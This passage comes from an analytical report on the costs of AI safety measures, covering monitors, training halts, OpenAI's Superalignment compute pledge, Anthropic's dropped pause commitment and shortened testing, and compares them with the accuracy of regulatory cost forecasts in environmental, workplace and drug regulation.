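| Total | $2,565m | $1,787m |

The $33m for idle chips covers only the 8 days of halt that the safety measure caused, with half of the chips doing other work. The delay costs the company $27.7m in sales a day for those 8 days, because its rivals launch while it waits. Subtracting the quarter of sales that it saves on serving customers leaves $166m. With the rivals' new models on the market, the lower score costs $3.6m in sales a day, which comes to $223m over 82 days after the same savings.

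The net cost is about $1.8bn, or 3.3% of the company's $55bn in annual sales. Adding up all the estimates gives $2.6bn, or 4.7%, which is 44% too high.

Most of the $1.8bn is for the monitor, so the monitor's price affects the total more than any other number in the table. If the monitor's overhead were 5% instead of 20%, the total would be about $660m, or 1.2% of sales. If the company couldn't rent chips and had to divert them from serving customers, the total would be about $3.4bn, or 6.2%. The halt, the delay and the lower score together cost $422m, which would recur in the second year only if the company halted training again or released another weakened model.

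If both rivals adopted the same measure at the same time, the company's loss from the delay would fall from $166m to $26m, and its loss from the lower score from $223m to $30m. It would no longer win customers by being safer than its rivals, so the $82m gain would disappear. The total would still be about $1.5bn, or 2.8% of sales, because a rule that binds every seller prevents most of the switching between them, but each seller still has to pay for its own monitor.

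## Why the cost of a measure nobody took is hard to observe

The invented company's $1.8bn is the price of a measure it takes. Developers also consider or promise safety measures and then don't carry them out. Critics and regulators want to know what these forgone measures would have cost, because the answer shows whether the developer could have afforded them. The argument that outsiders can't find out runs as follows:

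- Premise 1: A forgone measure leaves no bill.
- Premise 2: The measures that developers do take tend to be the cheap ones, so their costs don't carry over to the others.
- Premise 3: Costs fall with practice, so a first estimate isn't the lasting one.
- Premise 4: Safety and capability work share staff and chips, so nobody can cleanly separate their costs.
- Premise 5: The records that would help are private.
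- Conclusion: Outsiders can't observe what a forgone measure would have cost.

All five premises contain some truth, but each applies to some costs much more than to others.

### The missing bill

The invented company pays for extra chips to run its monitor. If it had decided against the monitor, there would be no payment, slower product or lost customers to count.

The cost of a measure the developer did take is also only partly observable. For example, nobody sees when the launch would have happened without the delay. If the developer decided against a delay, that date is the actual launch date, which is public, and the unknown is how long the measure would have taken. Engineers can often estimate that in advance, just as they can estimate a monitor's compute use from its overhead and the traffic it would cover.

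A company that skips a safety measure can't know what the measure would have found, or how long the repairs would have taken. Suppose four weeks of outside testing has a 20% chance of finding a fault that takes eight weeks to repair. The expected delay is 5.6 weeks, but the actual delay would be either four weeks or twelve, and a company that skips the tests never learns which. The cost of a skipped measure is therefore hard to observe for testing and investigation, but easier to estimate for anything a developer buys by the chip-hour.

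### Selection among measures

Suppose the invented company considers five more measures that would each add the same amount of safety. They cost $50m, $100m, $300m, $1bn and $3bn, and the company takes every one that costs less than $500m. Outsiders see the three it takes, which cost $150m on average. The two it rejects would have cost $2bn on average, about 13 times as much.

Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks, grouped safeguards into numbered levels. In May 2025 the company activated level 3, which mainly protects against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do this alone and "at reasonable costs", but warns that it may not be able to do the same for higher levels.

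This reasoning assumes that developers choose measures by cost. Redwood Research points out that a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will choose whatever satisfies them, and that a measure's visibility and checkability may matter more than its cost. If a regulator made the invented company take the $1bn measure, and it skipped the $100m one because nobody had asked for it, the measures taken would average $450m and the forgone ones $1.55bn. The forgone measures would then cost about three times as much on average, instead of 13 times. The bias is probably in the direction the premise claims, but its size depends on why the developer chose its measures, and some forgone measures will be cheap.

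### Costs that fall with practice

A developer deciding on a new measure has only a first estimate of its cost, which can become outdated, as the fall in Anthropic's classifier overhead showed. If a monitor costs $1bn in its first year and the cost then falls 30% each year, four years cost about $2.5bn. Multiplying the first-year cost by four gives $4bn.

The cost of a measure falls only if somebody practises using it. A company that refuses a measure learns nothing about reducing its cost, although it may later copy a rival's method. Published examples of falling costs are also a biased sample, because a team that cuts its overhead to 1% has more reason to write a paper than a team whose overhead stayed high. The premise that costs fall with practice therefore holds well for software that many developers use and improve. It is much weaker for a fixed waiting period, because practice does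 not shorten a thirty-day wait.

### Shared staff and chips

Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. The same records could help engineers find out why a training run failed. If the system costs $40m, an accountant could charge all or none of it to safety.

One way to estimate the cost of a safety measure is to subtract what the developer would have spent without it. If a system built for safety costs $40m and engineers would otherwise have spent $25m on a simpler one of their own, the safety measure costs $15m. This works as long as someone can justify the $25m estimate.

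The cost of a skipped measure is harder to observe when it consists of people's time. A researcher who would have spent half the year on safety tests spends it on capability research, and the difference doesn't appear in any accounts. The cost of skipping a measure is therefore mostly hidden for research, but much less so for dedicated systems such as classifiers.

### Private records

Much of what outsiders know about safety measures that companies didn't take comes from people who took a risk to talk about them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) relied on half a dozen anonymous sources, some of whom feared losing their jobs or their shares. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and he was embarrassed by it.

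Even employees may not know which safety measures their company has promised. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

Companies keep their records private today, but they could choose to open them, or a law could require it. Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and shares unredacted versions with most of its staff. The policy requires these reports to describe the safeguards in place and how well they work, but doesn't require them to include what the safeguards cost.

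### Declining to pay and being unable to pay

A developer declines a measure when it expects the cost to exceed the most it is willing to accept. Its refusal shows that the expected cost was above that limit, but not how large either was.

Suppose a $200m measure would lower the invented company's yearly chance of an incident from 25% to 15%. An incident would cost the company $356m, so the measure is worth only about $36m to it, and it refuses. If the incident would also do $3bn of damage to other firms, the measure is worth about $336m to the company and those firms combined. The company could easily have afforded the measure, which costs less than 0.4% of its annual sales.

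A measure's cost is prohibitive if the developer could not bear it however much it valued the result, for example because it would run out of money or permanently lose its place in the market. Companies have an incentive to call a cost prohibitive when they could have borne it but chose not to. A developer may also refuse a measure because its estimate was wrong, or because it would adopt the measure only if its rivals did the same.

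A refusal is more informative when we know what the same developer has accepted. If the invented company pays $1.8bn for one measure and refuses another that it believes is at least as protective, it probably expects the second to cost more than $1.8bn. This assumes that the company decides consistently and that the first measure did not use up its safety budget or make the second less useful.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

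In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Its two leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Leike, left in May 2024, and the company moved the other members, about 25 people, to different teams.

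All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%. Its quarterly compute budgets were far smaller, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The size of the shortfall depends on what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave several possible interpretations. For illustration, the table uses $1bn a year as the value of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and 1–2% of that as the amount the team received.

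| Reading of the pledge | Promised for the first year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | $200m | $180m–$190m |
| 5% in each of the four years | $50m | $30m–$40m |
| 1–2% for three years, and most of the pledge in the fourth | $10m–$20m | None |

Under the last interpretation, OpenAI kept its promise until it closed the team, but it had promised very little for the first three years.

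This evidence doesn't establish what keeping the pledge would have cost. The shortfall is calculated from the rental price of the withheld chips, but their opportunity cost depends on what OpenAI did with them instead, which is not public. The refusals show that managers valued those other uses more than the team's research.

Office politics may have been part of the reason. Five of the sources said the team's compute problems worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, who soon returned. The team had lost Sutskever, the one person with enough influence to win arguments about chips. If that is right, OpenAI became less willing to give the team chips, while the cost of the chips stayed the same. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would make the politics less important.

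It is hard to argue that the pledge was prohibitive for all four years, because it covered a fixed amount of compute while the company was growing very fast. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 was worth $5.8bn a year, Epoch AI's earlier figure for all of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. A fifth of that is $1.16bn, or 2.3% of the $50bn that Brockman said the company would spend in 2026. In the first year, the pledge would have taken a much larger share of a scarce supply, so the early refusals could reflect a high cost.

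OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. After Leike complained publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", Altman and Brockman thanked him and wrote that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They argued that testing models in development was more useful than theoretical work on future ones, but did not say what the 20% would have cost.

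### Shorter testing

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet its May launch date. A spokesperson said that the company had not cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for staff.

According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

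Cutting testing from six months to one week shortens it by about 25 weeks, but restoring the old practice could delay a launch by much less than that because, as with GPT-4, some of the testing could run alongside other work that the launch was waiting for.

The amount of testing may also have fallen by less than the time. Four testers working for 120 days do 480 days of work, and forty testers working for 10 days do 400. The calendar time falls by 92% but the work falls by only 17%, and automated tests could make up the rest. If OpenAI ran the same tests faster, it reduced the delay without giving up anything. If it dropped slow tests, such as those in which experts spend weeks looking for hidden abilities, it gave up something that extra computers can't easily replace. A list of the tests that OpenAI ran on each model would help to distinguish the two cases.

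The GPT-4o report is better evidence about priorities, because a launch date determined how long the tests ran. It shows that OpenAI valued launching on time more than whatever a longer test would have added. It doesn't show that a few more weeks would have been ruinous, and in August 2026 the company slowed a far more important model, Astra, to strengthen its safeguards.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

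Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability and the required safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

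Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet done the same.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders nevertheless think Anthropic broke its word. Williams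 and Freund take a middle position. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards.

The forgone measure here is a promise to pause under certain conditions, so its cost depends on how likely those conditions were. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. The company had therefore not skipped any identifiable pause by February 2026.

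The expected cost of the promise is the chance of a pause multiplied by its length and its cost per day. Waiting alone costs the invented company $27.7m a day in sales, or about $21m after the savings on serving customers. With a 5% chance of a 60-day pause, the expected cost is about $62m. With a 30% chance of a six-month pause, it is about $1.1bn, and probably more, because rivals would pull further ahead each month. Anthropic's decision to drop the promise doesn't show which of these figures was closer to its own estimate.

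Williams and Freund write that Anthropic concluded that meeting some of its old commitments alone would be prohibitively costly. A report by the research institute RAND, which Anthropic cites, supports this for the most extreme security, describing the highest of its five security levels as "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry was roughly level 4, so RAND's description of level 5 doesn't settle whether level 4 was achievable. The rest of Anthropic's case is based on the harm from falling behind, which depends on what rivals do.

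Anthropic's later behaviour suggests that it found some delays acceptable. Nine months after dropping the commitment, it announced its six-week delay to pre-training. The old commitment did not require this delay, but six weeks chosen by the company is a much smaller burden than a pause of unknown length.

The old commitment may also have distorted the evidence for estimating its cost. Williams and Freund note that declaring that a model had reached a new threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. If a company avoids a finding that would trigger a pause, its commitment appears to cost less than it does.

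### Trials, forecasts and logs

A developer can learn the cost of some measures without fully adopting them. It could give a monitored version of its product to a random 5% of customers for 30 days and compare their spending with everyone else's. If monitoring lowered spending by 3%, the invented company would lose $225,000 a day in sales during the trial, or about $6.8m in total.

The trial has to be large because customers differ widely in what they spend. Suppose the company has a million customers and the standard deviation of their spending is three times the average. With 50,000 customers in the trial, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.7 percentage points, so the company could only just detect a 3% loss. Comparing each customer's spending with their own earlier spending would narrow the interval. But no such trial can show how rivals would respond, or how a reputation for slowness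 would affect sales.

A staged roll-out suits measures that can't be applied to randomly chosen customers, such as a new contract term. The company introduces the measure in one region or product first and compares growth there with growth elsewhere, much as Anthropic could compare groups of customers to estimate the cost of its data retention rule. The estimate will be too low if the company starts, as it naturally might, with the customers least likely to object.

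For a measure that can't be tried, the company can ask several people for separate estimates before it decides. Engineers, sales staff and outside experts each write down a low, middle and high figure with their reasons, see one another's answers and then revise their own. If five people expect a test to delay a launch by 5, 8, 10, 14 and 40 days, the median is 10 days and the mean is 15.4. The person who said 40 may know about a problem the others missed, so the reasons matter as much as the median. The company should keep the forecasts to compare with the results of any measures it does take.

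Auditors could check these estimates against internal logs. For the 20% pledge, quarterly budgets and records of which jobs ran on which chips would show what share of the chips the Superalignment team received and what the remaining chips were used for. Anthropic's planned central records could allow similar checks if the company let outsiders use them.

The company has accepted outside review of its risk reports in some cases. Reviewers will see almost everything and publish their disagreements. But the review is mandatory only for highly capable models whose public reports omit important information, and it doesn't have to cover the cost of safeguards. Adding that topic would be a small change, since the reviewers already have access. Logs would still record only what happened, so reviewers would need the company's own forecasts to judge what a measure it didn't take would have cost.

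### A bound from a rival

If a similar company has taken the measure, its experience limits how much the measure could plausibly have cost. A developer that says it could not bear a two-week training halt, for example, has to explain why OpenAI could in August.

If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost", Anthropic promises in its policy to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. To keep that promise, Anthropic has to estimate what the safeguard cost the competitor.

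Suppose the invented company refuses to give outsiders 28 days to test its finished model before launch. Rival A, which is the same size, allowed 28 days of outside testing for its last model, and its daily sales rose from $150m to $180m after the launch.

The high estimate assumes the company's new model is a bigger improvement than Rival A's was and would add $45m a day. It counts all 28 days as delay and assumes a tenth of the business the company would have won from rivals goes elsewhere for a further 90 days. The low estimate assumes the company would have spent 20 days on its own tests anyway, and that outsiders could have worked at the same time. It uses Rival A's $30m a day and treats a quarter of those sales as postponed rather than lost.

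| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Days of delay caused | 8 | 28 |
| Sales lost per day | $22.5m | $45m |
| Loss from the delay, after savings on serving customers | $135m | $945m |
| Customers who stay away for 90 days | None | $253m |
| Testers and chips | $50m | $50m |
| Total | $185m | $1,248m |

The measure would have cost the company between 0.3% and 2.3% of its annual sales. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on the company's account of why it refused.

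The upper limit is reliable only if the invented company closely resembles Rival A. If Rival A's customers had signed yearly contracts and the invented company's customers pay by use, the invented company might lose far more of its customers during a delay. If it lost a third of the contested business for 90 days instead of a tenth, the upper total would rise to about $1.8bn. The limit would also be too low if Rival A's competitors launched new models just after it did, because their launches would have hidden part of what its own model added.

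## How accurate industry cost forecasts have been in other fields

Governments have often required safety measures in other industries after someone had forecast the cost. These cases have both an ex ante estimate, made before the rule took effect, and an ex post estimate, made afterwards from what happened. The ex post figure is still an estimate because it also depends on a baseline.

### Forecasts and outcomes

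The best-known comparison is *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future. They studied 28 rules, mostly from EPA or the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They looked for rules with both a government forecast and a fairly detailed later study, usually by an independent researcher. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. A forecast counted as accurate if the actual cost fell within 25% of it or within the forecast's own margin of error, according to an earlier version of the paper (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999).

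*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), by the EPA economist R. David Simpson, summarises other surveys, including Hart Hodges's 1997 study of industry's own forecasts, a 2005 review by the White House budget office and a 2006 study of British rules.

| Survey | Whose forecasts | Too high | Too low | About right or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges | Industry | 12 | 0 | 0 |
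| Harrington and colleagues | Regulators | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| White House budget office | Regulators | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British study | Regulators | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Industry's forecasts were the least accurate, and in 11 of Hodges's 12 cases they were more than double the later cost. But Harrington and colleagues point out that Hodges compared some forecasts with later forecasts, not actual costs, and paid too little attention to baselines. The surveys also overlap, since the White House took nine of its cases from Harrington's list.

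California's rules for low-emission cars allow a direct comparison of industry and government forecasts. In 1994 the state regulator expected the technology to add $114 to the cost of a car, while industry expected $788. A 1998 survey put the actual cost at $83, so the regulator's forecast was 37% too high and industry's was more than nine times the actual cost. The regulator ran the survey itself, but industry's forecast could be accurate only if the survey had greatly understated the cost.

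Later research found a smaller bias in government forecasts. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons across nine case studies and found that the forecasts tended to slightly overestimate both costs and benefits.

These studies are rare because the data are hard to get. *Retrospective Study of the Costs of EPA Regulations* (EPA, 2014) reports on four case studies covering five EPA rules. EPA had little complete information on what the required equipment and methods had cost, and it struggled to separate spending caused by a rule from firms' other spending. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) draws on peer-reviewed studies of just 13 significant EPA rules.

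### Cost per unit and total cost

A rule can cost less in total than forecast even if each firm that complies spends more than forecast. Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $1m each, or $100m altogether. If only 40 plants comply and each spends $1.5m, the total is $60m. The forecast of the total was 67% too high, although the forecast for each complying plant was too low.

OSHA's consultant expected three steel firms to spend about $91m to comply with the agency's 1976 rule on coke ovens, which turn coal into furnace fuel. A later survey found that they had spent $5m to $7m. A major reason was that the firms had not fully complied. Harrington and colleagues judged the forecast too high in total but too low per unit of pollution removed.

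OSHA's 1978 rule on lead in workplaces had a similar result. The agency expected firms to invest $150m in equipment, but by 1994 they had invested about $20m. The two figures are for different measures. OSHA had forecast the cost of cleaning the air, but firms mostly gave workers protective gear and better hygiene instead, and the air still contained more lead than the rule allowed.

Harrington and colleagues found much less bias in forecasts of cost per unit than in forecasts of total cost. EPA's and OSHA's unit cost forecasts were too high for six rules, too low for six, and accurate for the rest. Their total cost forecasts were too high mainly because the agencies overestimated how much pollution or exposure the rules would remove. Sometimes there was less pollution or exposure to begin with than the agencies thought, and sometimes firms did not comply.

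A total can also be right by accident, when errors in its parts offset each other. Ontario forecast that monitoring industrial wastewater would cost C$43.6m, and the actual cost was C$50.9m, close enough to count as accurate. But the forecast for metal mining was about 248% too high, and electricity companies paid almost twice what the province had expected.

The exception was rules that use economic incentives, such as charges or tradable permits, instead of telling each firm what to do. Forecasts of their cost per unit were consistently too high. These rules made up eight of the 25 in the 1999 version but are a tiny share of all regulation, so the sample may exaggerate how often forecasts are too high.

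### Sulphur dioxide permits

The US market in sulphur dioxide permits is the most cited example of an exaggerated forecast. Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. A 1990 law limited total emissions and gave plants permits that each allowed one ton. Plants that could cut emissions cheaply could sell spare permits to plants that couldn't, so in theory the permit price should equal the marginal cost of cutting emissions. The limits took effect in 1995 for 263 of the most polluting generating units and in 2000 for nearly all fossil-fuelled plants.

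Forecasts of the cost per ton varied widely.

| Forecast | Cost or price per ton |
|---|---|
| Highest early industry estimates | $1,500 |
| ICF, a consultancy, in 1990, for the first phase | $199–226 |
| ICF in 1990, for 2010, with the second phase fully in force | $564–740 |
| Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, in 1993 | $273 |

Permits sold for $131 at the first government auction in March 1993. The price fell to just under $70 in early 1996 and was about $150 at the start of 1999. Industry's highest forecast, $1,500, was about ten times the 1999 price. Dallas Burtraw, an economist whom Harrington and colleagues cite, thought the right comparison was between a forecast of about $250 and an actual price of around $125, which makes the forecast double the price.

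Montero and Ellerman (1998), in *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, worked out why permit prices were lower than forecast. They started from the $273 forecast because it was detailed and stated its assumptions. They then built a model of the permit market and added what the forecasters had missed, which lowered the price to $106. The actual average in 1995–96 was $105. The dollar figures in the table apply their percentages to the $167 difference between $273 and $106.

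| Cause | Share of the gap | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpectedly cheap low-sulphur coal from the western US | 60% | $100 |
| Investments that companies could not reverse | 27% | $45 |
| Extra plants joining voluntarily, and heavier use of plants with sulphur-removing equipment | 13% | $22 |

The coal was cheap mainly because laws passed in 1976 and 1980 had let railways set their own freight rates, and the emissions law had little to do with it. The average rate for moving coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants in the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993, according to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012). Many plants switched to this coal to save money, and emissions were already falling before the limits began. In *The declining trend in sulfur dioxide emissions*, Ellerman and Montero (1998) attribute most of the decline from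 1985 to 1993 to the lower rail rates.

Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about two thirds of the early emission cuts to the permit programme and the other third to the railways. Their figures are shares of the tons cut, while Montero and Ellerman's 60% is a share of the price gap, so the two estimates are compatible. Both are inexact, because the permit market may itself have encouraged railways to invest and compete for power plants' business.

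Costs also depended on the design of the rule. A law requiring every plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, could have stopped companies from saving money by switching to low-sulphur coal. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (*Sulfur Dioxide Control*, 2000) estimate that, at plants using this coal, new technology and lower coal prices had more than halved the marginal cost of reducing emissions since 1985.

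The irreversible investments are an unusual cause, because the high forecast itself helped lower the price. Suppose a scrubber costs $185 to build and $65 to run for each ton of sulphur dioxide it removes. A company that expects permits to cost $273 per ton will build it, since the total of $250 is cheaper. If permits turn out to cost $105, the company will keep running the scrubber, because running it costs only $65. This leaves more permits for other companies, which lowers the price further. The company has spent $250 per ton, but anyone judging by the permit price would think it had spent $105.

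The total cost of the first phase was about what ICF had forecast. ICF expected $450m to $860m a year, and the cost in 1995 was $726m, according to a later survey. That averaged $187 a ton, well above the market price of a permit. Scrubbers accounted for 64% of the spending but only 45% of the emissions cuts.

Permit prices later moved for other reasons. They rose above $1,200 in 2005 after the government adopted much tighter limits. Hurricanes and railway track failures added to the rise. A court rejected those limits in 2008, and new rules then restricted trading between states. By 2012 a permit cost 56 cents. Industry's $1,500 forecast would look fairly accurate if compared with the 2005 price.

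### The price of a day's delay for a new drug

Drug companies have long claimed that each day of delay in developing a drug costs up to $8m, usually giving a range that starts at $600,000. Only a very successful drug earns $8m a day, or $2.9bn a year. The high figure probably came from dividing the annual sales of such a drug by 365. It spread through presentations and sales material, often from firms selling software or patient recruitment for clinical trials. These firms had good reason to repeat it, because a service that saves ten days looks cheap if each day is worth $8m.

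In the 2024 paper *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development*, Zachary Smith, Joseph DiMasi and Kenneth Getz of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development put lost sales at about $500,000 a day, a sixteenth of the $8m. They put the additional cost of running a mid-stage or late-stage trial at about $40,000 a day.

The difference comes mostly from which drugs are counted. If one drug in ten sells $8m a day and the other nine sell $150,000 each, the average is $935,000. Only a company that already knows it has the best-selling drug should use $8m.

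Even $500,000 is too high for a drug still in trials, because the drug may never reach the market. If it has a 60% chance of approval, a day's delay loses an expected $300,000 in sales. The $40,000 is added only if the delay makes the trial itself longer, not if it comes from waiting for the regulator after the trial has ended.

### Costs that matched or exceeded the forecast

Nuclear power is the main example of costs far above forecast. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost 207% more to build than their owners first estimated, excluding financing. At that rate, a plant forecast to cost $1bn would have cost about $3.1bn.

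Safety rules caused only part of this 207% overrun. Regulators changed their requirements while plants were under construction, particularly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and builders had to redo finished work. But builders also started with incomplete designs and managed some projects badly. If the rules caused a third of the overrun on the $1bn plant, they added about $690m.

Owners of nuclear plants wanted approval to build, so they had a different incentive from companies opposing a rule. Harrington and colleagues describe how Robert Moses, who ran New York's public works for decades, deliberately underestimated the costs of his projects to win quick approval, then asked for more money once construction had begun.

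Honest forecasters can make the same error. Suppose three designs would each cost $100m, and engineers estimate them at $80m, $100m and $120m. The buyer chooses the $80m design, which then overruns by 25%, even though the estimates were right on average.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how a forecast can miss a whole kind of cost. The European Commission had expected replacing the member states' separate privacy laws with one to save businesses about €2.3bn a year. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the regulation led about a third of the available apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half.

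Many of the apps that left had few users, so losing them may not have mattered much. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so launching fewer apps leads to fewer successful ones. The researchers used a model of the app market to estimate that in the long run the regulation reduces both app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third. Google was also changing its own store rules in those years, which makes the regulation's effect harder to isolate. The estimate does not include the benefits of better privacy.

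The Commission's saving and the loss of apps could both be real, because they are different quantities. The Commission counted what existing businesses would spend on following the law but not the products that nobody would launch. Harrington and colleagues report that US agencies' analyses also left out discouraged investment and slower innovation. Some economic models suggest that the long-run cost to society of environmental regulation is 30–50% higher than what firms spend on compliance.

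Forecasts have also been too low for smaller rules. When EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, it correctly predicted what farmers would use instead but overestimated how well the substitutes worked. A virus then spread through potato crops and may alone have caused more than $100m of losses, compared with EPA's forecast of $135m for the whole ban. A rule requiring a third brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast. Harrington and colleagues left it out of their survey because it was neither an environmental nor a workplace rule.

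### Why forecasts are wrong

Many forecasts are too high because they assume firms will use existing technology. Regulators often have to show firms can meet a rule, so they add up the price of equipment already on sale. When OSHA limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, its technical consultant expected the rule to cost $1bn. Within a year, manufacturers had a new process that removed much more of the chemical, and the actual cost was between $228m and $278m.

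Innovation takes time, however. The 1986 forecast for phasing out CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, did not account for the substitute that most new American cars would use in their air conditioning from 1991. Nobody could produce it commercially in 1986, and companies searched hard for alternatives while the government was still writing the rule. If the rule had taken effect immediately, the 1986 forecast might have been nearly right.

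Forecasters sometimes estimate the worst case on purpose. The EPA office that sets limits on industrial water pollution normally tried to estimate an upper bound, because a forecast that proves too low can embarrass an agency or weaken its position in court. Regulators also tend to soften rules between the proposal and the final version, sometimes days before publication, and they don't always update the cost estimate.

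Underestimates of a rule's cost are more likely to be corrected than overestimates, because companies complain loudly if an agency underestimates their costs but have little reason to point out an overestimate. OSHA overlooked a cheap substitute when it forecast the cost of its 1987 formaldehyde rule, and its forecast for metal foundries was nearly double the actual cost. Harrington and colleagues think somebody would probably have caught the mistake if it had made the forecast too low.

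Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate the cost of a rule they oppose, but even an honest estimate can be too high. An engineer asked what a proposed rule would cost may quote the price of standard equipment. Few companies will pay to look for a cheaper method before they know whether the rule will take effect.

### Why there is no standard discount

Simpson argues that the evidence doesn't support cutting every new forecast by a fixed percentage, even if most past forecasts were too high.

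His first reason is that costs are often skewed, with many cheap outcomes and a few very expensive ones. Suppose nine rules out of ten cost $50m and the tenth costs $550m, and nobody can tell in advance which one that will be. The best forecast for each is the average, $100m. That forecast is twice the actual cost for nine of the rules, but the ten forecasts add up to $1bn, which is what the rules cost. Halving every forecast would underestimate the total by $500m.

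Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. Simpson imagines a rule that will cost either 50 or 150, with equal probability. A forecast of 100 is unbiased, but the ratio is 2 in one case and 0.67 in the other. The average ratio is 1.33, which makes the forecast appear a third too high.

Simpson's own test compared 18 pairs of forecast and actual total costs from the US, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain. If forecasts are unbiased, a straight line fitted to actual costs against forecasts should have a slope of 1 and pass through zero. The slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and the line passed close enough to zero that he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. But a slope of 0.8 would also fit the data, so forecasts could be about 25% too high on average.

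The sample is also weak. Only seven of the 28 rules in Harrington's survey had usable figures for both totals, and only one of the 18 pairs came from an EPA rule. Simpson warns against making too much of the result. Nobody can check the forecasts for rules that governments never adopted, and those may include many of the most expensive ones.

Individual forecasts were far off in both directions. One was 11.2 times the actual cost, and another was only 0.207 times the actual cost. If a new forecast of $100m were off by the same factors, the actual cost could be as low as $9m or as high as $483m. Halving the forecast would have given roughly the right cost for sulphur dioxide permits, but only about a sixth of the actual cost for the average nuclear plant.

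## Testing a claim that an AI safety measure costs too much

Some forecasts of what a safety rule will cost have been too high and others too low, so no standard discount will correct a developer's figure. To judge the figure, a reader has to check how the developer got it and what else must be true for the cost to be too high.

### Five claims in one

A developer that says it can't afford a safety measure is usually making five claims at once.

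| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure costs a given amount | A breakdown that outsiders can recalculate, with a stated baseline | The amount includes work the company would do anyway, or counts one loss twice |
| That amount is large for this developer | Paying it would use up the company's cash or wipe out its profit | The company recently spent more on something optional |
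| No cheaper version exists | Engineers tried alternatives and recorded the results | A rival or a research team does the same job for less |
| Rivals will not bear the cost | Competitors are ready to launch and have no similar measure | The rule binds every seller |
| The loss would be permanent | Customers sign long contracts with whoever launches first | Customers came back after earlier delays |

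A measure can be prohibitive without meeting all five conditions. If it would bankrupt a company, it is prohibitive even if every rival has to pay for it too. Rich companies can rarely claim that a measure would bankrupt them, so their case usually depends on rivals not having to pay for it and on the losses being permanent.

Suppose the managers of the invented company say that its $1.5bn monitor costs too much and that no cheaper version exists. The monitor would take 2.7% of the company's $55bn in sales, and 6% of the $25bn left for staff and everything else after the company pays $30bn for compute. This is a serious expense, but the company could pay it. The claim that no cheaper version exists looks weak, because a monitor with a 5% overhead would cost $375m.

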